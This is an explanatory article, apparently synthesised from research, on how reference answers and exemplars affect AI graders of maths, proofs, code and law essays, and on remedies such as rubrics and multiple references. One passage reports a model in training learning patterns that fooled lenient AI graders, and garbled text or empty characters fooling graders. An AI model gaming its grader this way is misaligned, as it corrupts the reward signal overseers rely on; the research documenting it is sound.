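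Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a small reasoning model attempt each of about 250,000 problems four times. A widely used checker marked 226,000 of the responses wrong. Two AI graders reviewed these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the graders on only one.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, like the 28.5% in the legal study. The false-negative rate is much lower. The model must have produced about a million responses. If nearly all of them were in the required format and the accepted ones were right, about 860,000 were correct, and the checker rejected roughly 10% of those. The true figure would be higher if many responses were in the wrong format, because the researchers left those out.

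In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the false-negative rate directly and got a similar result. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets and used GPT-4o to decide which matched the reference answer. Rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of a strong reasoning model's correct responses. They rejected as many as 22% on the hardest dataset and more than 40% on a set of general science questions. More than 99% of the responses they accepted were correct.

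The cause is clearer here than with an AI grader. A rule-based checker doesn't assess a response's argument or length, so when it rejects a correct answer, it must have failed to match that answer to the reference. Xu and colleagues found that the most common obstacles were ordinary language in one of the two answers, formatting, and notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality. These answers differ from the reference only in form. The AI graders in both studies also compared responses with the reference, so they may have missed correct answers that contradicted a faulty reference, although those in *TinyV* did identify three questions with wrong reference answers.

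Huang and colleagues also found that false negatives became more common as the models being checked became stronger. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complicated and can be written in more ways.

### What wrongly rejected answers do to training

In the training method that both groups used, a model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. The method then calculates each attempt's advantage, which determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to produce similar responses:

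advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. One gives an angle as 90°, like the reference, and the other gives it as 0.5π. If the checker accepts both, the average reward is 0.25 and each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73. If it accepts only the first, that attempt's advantage rises to +2.65, while the second gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts. Training then makes the model less likely to write the correct answer 0.5π.

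If the checker rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Xu and colleagues found that this was common early in training. The checker marked every attempt wrong on 50% of problems, while the AI graders did so on 35%.

In this experiment, false negatives averaged about 20% of attempts throughout training, although one might expect the model to learn the checker's preferred notation quickly. The researchers deliberately chose difficult problems, so the rate may be lower in ordinary training.

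An AI grader can recheck responses that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues added one, the trained model's average score on several mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3. But some AI graders that were better at recognising correct answers were easier to fool during training. The model learned to produce patterns that these graders wrongly marked as correct. In a separate test, garbled text and empty characters fooled graders that wrote out their reasoning. A grader that accepts more unusual answers may therefore also accept more wrong ones.

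### Proofs by another method

Proofs are a good place to look for conformity because there are often several ways to prove the same result, and no final answer settles whether a proof is right. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts scored them from 0 to 7, with instructions to credit valid methods that differed from the official solutions. Six AI graders then scored the same proofs with and without a reference solution, and also with a marking scheme that one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written from the reference solution.

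In the table, a positive bias means a grader gave higher marks than the experts on average. The error is the average distance from the experts' marks in either direction.

| Grader | Bias, no reference | Bias, reference | Bias, marking scheme | Error, no reference | Error, reference | Error, marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
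| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 |

All six graders were too generous without a reference and became less generous and more accurate with one. The marking scheme helped considerably more, though some of the graders' agreement with the experts is probably due to the experts having used the same scheme. The main danger in grading these proofs seems to be giving bad ones too much credit.

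These averages could still hide a penalty for unusual proofs. If 20 of the 435 proofs were valid but used a different method from the reference, and the reference led a grader to take three points off each, the grader's average mark would fall by only 0.14 points. Because most of the proofs were flawed, a grader could also become more accurate overall by marking everything more strictly, while marking some good proofs too low.

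One of the problems, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, shows how a valid proof might lose marks. The problem relies on the fact that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have all its roots real and distinct. For example, F(x) = x⁴ + ax³ + b, where b is not zero, can't have four distinct real roots because its x² and x terms are missing. The reference solution proves the general fact in two ways, both of which are easy to follow in this case.

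The first uses Rolle's theorem, which implies that a polynomial's derivative has a root between any two real roots of the polynomial. If F had four distinct real roots, its derivative would have at least three. But the derivative is 4x³ + 3ax² = x²(4x + 3a), which is zero only at 0 and −3a/4.

The second uses Descartes' rule of signs. A polynomial has at most as many positive roots as there are sign changes in its list of coefficients, and the same rule applied to F(−x) limits the number of negative roots. Whatever the signs of a and b, the two limits add up to at most 2, so F has at most two real roots.

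A third proof, which is not in the reference solution, uses the reciprocals of the four roots. Because the coefficients of x and x² are zero, the reciprocals add up to 0, and so do the products of each pair. The square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus twice the sum of the paired products, so the squares of the reciprocals also add up to 0. This is impossible if all four roots are real.

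The marking scheme gives 2 of the 7 points for a complete proof by Rolle or Descartes, and it caps the total at 5 if this part is flawed. Suppose a student writes a perfect solution using a general version of the third proof. A grader that uses the scheme as a checklist might give it 5, while one that checks the argument should give it 7. The experts were told to check the argument. The results above don't separate proofs by method, so we can't tell whether the AI graders did the same.

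In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about correct proofs. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its own solutions to 90 difficult problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a second set of solutions by various models. In one condition, it had no reference. In the others, it first picked from a collection of correct solutions to the same problem the group most similar to the solution it was grading.

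On the 90 problems, adding a similar reference solution reduced the average error from 1.76 to 1.58 points, and adding a rubric based on that solution reduced it to between 1.19 and 1.36. Nearly all of the improvement came from incomplete proofs, because the grader gave correct proofs 6 or 7 points under every method. There was no sign that a reference made the grader reject a correct proof.

This result is reassuring about references that use the same approach as the proof being graded. It provides little evidence about a grader whose only reference uses a different approach. The grader was told to treat any contradiction with the reference solution as an error, which could be harmful in that situation because two valid proofs can appear to contradict each other if they define a symbol differently or split the problem into different cases.

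Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which is to give graders correct proofs that use different methods and vary the method in the reference. Some developers avoid relying on AI graders for proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an AI grader that sees a reference solution and marking guidelines, but uses human experts' grades for its main results.

### Real students are harder to mark

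The proofs in both studies came from AI models. Students' work may be less like the reference, and Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that AI graders mark it less accurately than AI-written solutions. They compared 224 handwritten exam responses from high-school students with 224 AI-written solutions to the same 14 problems. Four AI graders marked both sets using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The table shows how often a grader's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points.

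| Grader | Students' solutions | AI-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Two human markers' scores never differed by two or more points on a sample of 50 students' solutions, so the task was not inherently ambiguous.

The researchers found that most of Gemini's 64 large errors on students' work were probably too generous, rather than penalties for departing from the reference. In 26 cases, Gemini rated the seriousness of a mistake differently from the expert, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In 20 others, it deducted too little for gaps in the logic. In the remaining 18, skipped steps or unusual formatting led it to misgrade the work. Conformity to the reference is most likely to be found in these 18, though a skipped step could cause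 a grading error even without a reference.

Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly marked solutions in a standard format while keeping the reasoning the same. Gemini was still at least two points off on 64 of them, so untidy formatting explains few of the errors. Giving the grader two other marked responses to the same problem didn't help much, and Gemini and Qwen still matched the expert's exact mark less than 40% of the time. The graders always had the reference solution, so the experiment can't show whether having it made them harsher or more lenient toward unusual work.

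### Code that fails someone else's tests

In programming, an exemplar can affect the verdict even if no grader reads it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model changes the code to fix a problem, and a program runs tests to check the fix. The tests generally come from the fix that the project's developers accepted.

Tests that check a program's behaviour can pass two fixes that share no text, so they are more tolerant than a grader that compares the text of one fix with another. But the tests can also check details that belong only to the accepted fix. For example, a bug report might ask for a program to refuse negative ages. If the accepted fix shows the message "Age must not be negative" and the test checks for those exact words, a fix that refuses negative ages with the message "Enter an age of 0 or more" will fail even though it does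 what the report asked.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. OpenAI's reasons were that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems during training.

These two faults can make each other worse. A model that has memorised the accepted fix may reproduce the exact message or function name the test requires, while a model that solves the problem independently has to guess it, so the test can favour memorisation over skill.

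However, a count of faulty tests doesn't show how often tests reject correct fixes. A test that checks one odd detail might reject nearly every independent fix or hardly any, depending on how many programmers make the same choice as the reference. To measure the rate, reviewers would have to sample fixes, judge which ones work without relying on the tests, and count how many of those the tests reject.

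### A missing citation in Thai law essays

An essay can reach the right conclusion through different reasoning from the model answer's. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 AI graders marked the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All of them had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer, and gave marks out of 10.

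The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to a question on company law. Each answer reached the correct conclusion but didn't cite Section 1023/1, an exception protecting people who deal with a company in good faith. The model answer treats this exception as decisive. The grading rules give 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how serious a missing citation is.

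| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A applied the model answer most strictly. For the first answer, examiners B and C thought the student had explained the idea of good faith well enough without naming the section. Most of the AI graders were closer to B and C, and 22 of the 26 gave the three answers an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's marks, and only on two of the three answers.

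The grader who insisted most strictly on the model answer was therefore a human, although the AI graders noticed the omission. The three in the table mentioned Section 1023/1 every time they explained their marks for these answers, and they usually gave slightly lower marks than B and C. The answers may also have been incomplete rather than sound but unorthodox, so A may have been right to penalise them.

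Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had the three AI graders in the table mark all 15 answers without the model answer. Agreement was 0.77 with the model answer and 0.47 without it, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders. The largest change in one grader's mark for a single answer was 3.5 points.

The model answer seems to have made the graders agree much more, though both figures are imprecise because there were only 15 answers. The graders may have agreed more because they understood the law better or because they were all checking for the same citations. The marks that the three disputed answers received without the model answer would help to distinguish these explanations. If those marks were much higher, and the graders still recognised the good-faith exception, the model answer probably caused the deduction.

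## How can exemplars be used without rewarding resemblance?

A remedy for conformity needs to be tested on good answers that differ from the exemplar. Most of the evidence below instead reports average agreement with human markers. Rewriting the reference is the only remedy with results grouped by how closely responses resembled the exemplar.

### Several references instead of one

Several exemplars can show a grader that good answers vary, provided the exemplars differ in the ways that answers do. The easiest way to produce them is to have an AI model paraphrase one reference. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called Div-Ref, which produced ten versions of each human-written reference, scored every response against all ten, and averaged the scores. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.44 for summaries and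 from 0.25 to 0.27 for story endings.

Each response now needs to be marked ten times, and averaging ten marks might have helped a little even with the same reference every time. The paraphrases also differ only in wording, so an answer that uses an unexpected method will differ from all ten.

Collecting references that use different methods addresses this problem more directly. Mahdavi and colleagues collected solutions from an online forum and matched each proof with the most similar group of them. This reduced errors on a set of 90 problems. They also tested the method on AI-written solutions to problems from 2025, starting with 385 and discarding most of those that had scored zero. The matched reference alone barely reduced the average error, from 2.32 to 2.27 points out of 7. Adding a rubric written from that reference cut it to between 1.26 and 1.50.

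The full procedure takes five calls to the model, but the results of three steps (grouping the references, analysing them and writing the rubric) can be reused for every response to the same problem, so each new proof needs only two calls. Finding reference solutions is probably harder, because a teacher's new exam question may have only one, whereas Olympiad problems often have many published solutions.

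### Rewriting the reference to fit the response

In Zhang and colleagues' own method, an AI model improves the response, and the grader then uses the improved version as the reference. In one of their examples, a response converts 15°C to 77°F and the improved version changes this to 59°F, so the grader can find the mistake by comparing the two. A response with an unusual approach should get a reference with the same approach, so the grader has less reason to penalise it for being unusual.

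When the grader has to choose between two responses, the method picks one at random and has it revised into a reference, with the other shown to the reviser as guidance. Revising each response separately gave references that favoured the response they came from, and merging the two produced incoherent text. Choosing at random should even out any remaining advantage over many pairs, but that advantage could still affect the verdict on a particular pair.

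The table shows how often GPT-4's choices matched human ones on three sets of response pairs.

| Dataset | No reference | GPT-4's own answer as reference | Revised response as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

Using a revised response as the reference gives modest gains over an ordinary reference, and none on LLMBar, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its instructions usually having a single ideal response. The difference was largest for story endings, where a human-written reference lowered GPT-4's rank correlation with human scores from 0.33 to 0.25, while a revised response raised it to 0.35. The endings being graded had little in common with the human-written ones, so an ordinary reference was of little help in grading them. In translation, where the human references already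 resembled the responses, revision made almost no difference.

They also grouped MT-Bench responses by similarity to GPT-4's own answer. Choosing the response closer to that answer matched human choices more often when similarity was high, while GPT-4 without a reference was about equally accurate in every group. This is evidence that a reference helps less when responses differ from it. But the groups contained both good and bad responses, so the result doesn't show how often good responses that differed from the reference lost.

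Revision doubles the number of model calls, but extra computing alone doesn't explain the gains. Marking three times without a reference and taking a majority vote used more computing than revision and did worse on all three datasets.

More seriously, the reviser may overlook a mistake. The reference will then repeat it, and the wrong answer will look perfect. On JudgeBench, the set of difficult questions that Subramanian also used, revision raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 52.6% to 63.7% overall but lowered it from 69.6% to 64.3% on mathematics. Current models would probably catch more mistakes. In an exam, revision would also produce a different reference for each student's work, which would make it harder to explain to two students why their marks differ.

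### Turning the reference into a rubric

A rubric can keep the requirements of a reference answer and leave out its incidental details. In Ma and colleagues' study, for example, marking schemes helped graders more than the reference solutions behind them did. Adding the solutions to the scheme helped only o3, the strongest of the six graders, whose average error fell from 1.07 to 0.96 points out of 7.

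o3 scored proofs that experts had given 5 to 7 about 0.8 points higher with the reference and scheme than without, so these materials did not make it harsher on good proofs in general. However, most of those proofs may have used the expected method. When the researchers replaced the scheme with a newly generated one, o3 agreed less with the experts, so part of the measured benefit came from o3 using the same scheme as the experts.

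Ma and colleagues also read 50 solutions on which their best grader had often disagreed with the experts. The grader had given too many marks to some proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but whose central claims were false. Evidently, a grader can reward resemblance to a rubric as well as to an exemplar.

Whether a rubric based on a reference answer rewards resemblance depends partly on how it is written. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics automatically, reports an experiment in which an AI model compared responses with an expert's answer, listed the flaws it found, and turned them into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices. For example, if the expert's plan for a day in Rome began at the Colosseum, a criterion could require starting there.

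One safeguard is to give credit for a complete argument even if it skips the reference's intermediate steps. The rubric in *PACE* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to prove mathematical conjectures, divides each theorem into smaller claims, but "unused reference lemmas need not be established". A separate verdict on the whole theorem allows for proofs by other routes. Mahdavi and colleagues similarly awarded points for proving an intermediate result or anything equivalent to it. On the 2025 problems, this reduced the average error from 1.49 with their plain rubric to 1.26.

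Dividing a rubric too finely can make grading worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and a safety test. Using a single rubric in one prompt reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with the baseline graders. Grading each criterion separately consistently did worse than simpler methods. These graders had no reference answers, so the result is about rubrics in general.

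### Anchors that include unusual good work

A set of anchor papers can include two very different papers with the same high score, each with a note on why it earned that score. This gives the grader evidence that the score doesn't depend on the features in which the papers differ. The set should still cover the other score levels, because a single mid-scale example can pull scores toward its own.

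Xiong and colleagues came close to this by using five analysed anchors and including a warning about other combinations of features. But they didn't deliberately choose unusual anchors or report results for unusual stories separately.

The main drawback is the expert time required. If 2% of 500 trial responses are both good and unusual, the experts have about ten to choose from, and they may disagree about several of those. They could write extra responses themselves, but these might not resemble student work. The unusual anchor may also become a second template, and answers unlike either anchor may still lose marks.

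### Telling the grader to accept other methods

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, to give equal credit for valid alternatives, with a strict one, to penalise any departure from the marking scheme. Graders had the reference solution and the scheme in both cases. Bias is how far a grader's marks were above or below the experts' on average, in points out of 7.

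| Grader | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict | Rank correlation, flexible | Rank correlation, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

In Ma and colleagues' study, the strict instruction lowered every grader's marks by about the same amount, 0.3 to 0.4 points. This helped the two graders that had been too generous and hurt the one that hadn't. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong graders can handle flexibility while weaker ones need firmer guidance, but the results may instead reflect how generous each grader was to begin with. All three ranked the proofs less well under the strict instruction, so for a generous grader it might be better to keep the flexible instruction and adjust the marks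 afterwards. The differences in ranking are small, though, and each problem had only three proofs to rank.

Telling a grader to accept alternatives doesn't guarantee that it will recognise them. The graders in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* were told to accept them, but still gave some correct answers almost no marks when the official solution had been corrupted.

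Listing alternative correct answers is safer when an examiner can foresee them. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) describes a rubric that lists them for questions about computer commands. For example, a student could print the first five lines of a file with "head -n 5 notes.txt" or "sed 5q notes.txt". The prompt with this rubric also added other criteria and penalties for common mistakes, so comparing it with the basic prompt can't isolate the effect of listing alternatives.

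Small changes in a prompt's tone can also have large effects on marking. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues added a short "strict grader" introduction to the prompt for marking two computer-science exams (*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, 2026). The introduction made the marks of 14 out of 17 open models badly inaccurate, and three models stopped grading altogether. Further training on about 3,900 marked examples nearly removed this sensitivity in five small models, but few teachers have that many marked answers.

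### Comparing responses with each other

Graders can also compare responses with each other instead of with an exemplar. Ma and colleagues tested two versions of this on a related task, choosing the best of 16 proofs that o3 had written for each of 29 problems. One version compared every pair of proofs, which takes 120 comparisons per problem, and the other used a knockout tournament, which takes 15.

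Both chose better proofs than random selection, but did worse than a grader that scored each proof separately with the reference solution and marking scheme, using the median of five markings. The proofs that grader chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best proofs available. It needed 80 markings per problem, which is fewer than the number of comparisons in the full set but many more than in the knockout.

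Choosing the best proof is easier than grading a class, because comparisons produce only a ranking and someone still has to set the pass mark. Even without an exemplar, the grader might prefer the more familiar of two equally good responses.

### What the controls in a German law benchmark can reveal

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, had 32 AI models write full legal opinions on 81 cases from a course that prepares students for the German state examination. Three AI graders scored each opinion against a reference solution, and the researchers took the median score. They also submitted three control answers for each case to check what the top and bottom of the scale meant.

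| Answer submitted | Score out of 100 | Fault that the control could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The case's own reference solution | 100 in all 81 cases | The graders never give full marks |
| Another case's reference solution | 0 | The graders reward expert legal prose and many citations even when these don't answer the question |
| The facts of the case, repeated | 0 | The graders reward the right names and events without any legal analysis |

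The graders passed all of these checks, but a grader that only measured resemblance to the reference could pass them too, because the one good answer was identical to the reference and the two bad ones were very different from it. Zubaer and colleagues call the controls "the easy case", since the graders could see the reference.

The graders here may be rewarding conformity. Under their prompt, an opinion must reach the same result as the reference, with a similar level of detail, to earn full marks. Its structure should also be similar, and graders may credit extra material only if they are certain it is legally correct. Across the 32 models, average scores correlated at 0.94 with the overlap between the opinions' legal citations and the reference's. This could be because better models cite the right provisions, because the graders reward matching citations, or both.

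As a further check, Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, grade 21 of the opinions. It ranked them similarly (a correlation of 0.85) but was harsher on those the panel had scored highly. Its explanations suggest that the panel was too lenient about invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions. No human experts graded the opinions, so it's unclear which graders were right.

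Two more controls would reveal much more about conformity. One is a correct solution that uses a different valid method, and the other is a copy of the reference with a decisive conclusion reversed. A grader that rewards resemblance would tend to mark the first too low and the second too high. A third option, drawn from the physics study's false solutions, is to keep the correct answer and corrupt the reference.

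### A test that separates quality from resemblance

A full test would include every combination of quality and resemblance. Using the earlier question about why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, with the exemplar "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood", the four kinds of answer might be:

| | Resembles the exemplar | Differs from the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Metal carries heat away from the hand faster than wood | Your skin loses warmth more quickly when you touch the metal one |
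| Wrong | Wood conducts heat away from the hand faster than metal | The metal spoon is at a lower temperature |

*Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of programming contests, uses labels that cover half of this design. Reviewers first decide whether an AI model's proposed algorithm is correct and, if it is, record whether it is the same as the official one. A test for conformity would also need wrong algorithms to be compared with the official one.

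The people who judge correctness should not see the exemplar, and someone else should judge resemblance. The same AI grader then marks every answer with and without the exemplar, preferably several times. The measure of conformity among correct answers is how much the exemplar widens the gap in acceptance between the two groups:

conformity effect = (similar − different, with exemplar) − (similar − different, without exemplar)

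Researchers can check the result by swapping the exemplar. If resemblance is affecting the marks, using the sentence about skin losing warmth as the new exemplar should raise marks for answers like it and lower marks for answers about conduction. If the same answers lose marks with either exemplar, something other than resemblance is probably responsible.

In a hypothetical example, a grader with an exemplar accepts 97% of correct answers that resemble the exemplar and 70% of those that don't. Without the exemplar, it accepts 88% and 86%. The gap is 27 percentage points with the exemplar and 2 without it, so the conformity effect is 25 points. A study would need a fair number of correct answers that don't resemble the exemplar to detect this effect. With 100 of them, the fall from 86% to 70% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, treating the two sets of marks as independent.

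Whether the exemplar looks helpful overall depends on the share, s, of correct answers that resemble it. The grader accepts 97s + 70(1 − s) percent of correct answers with the exemplar and 88s + 86(1 − s) percent without it.

| Correct answers that resemble the exemplar | Accepted with exemplar | Accepted without exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| 64% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 30% | 78.1% | 86.6% |

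The exemplar gains 9 points on similar answers and loses 16 on different ones, so it helps overall only if more than 16 / (9 + 16) = 64% of answers are similar to it. The share might be well above 64% in a class that has just learned one method, and below it in a national exam with students from many schools. A school that tests its grader on such a class could therefore wrongly conclude that the exemplar would help on the exam.

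Even above the break-even share, the exemplar causes more correct answers to be rejected among students whose answers are divergent. At a share of 80%, it reduces the number of rejections per 1,000 correct answers from 124 to 84, but raises the number among the 200 divergent answers from 28 to 60.

The calculation leaves out wrong answers. If the exemplar also stops the grader from accepting many wrong answers, a school might reasonably use the exemplar even when fewer than 64% of correct answers resemble it.

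Adding a second exemplar that uses a different method would help because more correct answers would resemble at least one exemplar. If that share rose from 30% to 70% and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the grader would accept 88.9% of correct answers with the exemplars and 87.4% without them. It would still reject 30% of the correct answers that resembled neither exemplar, compared with 14% if it had no exemplars.
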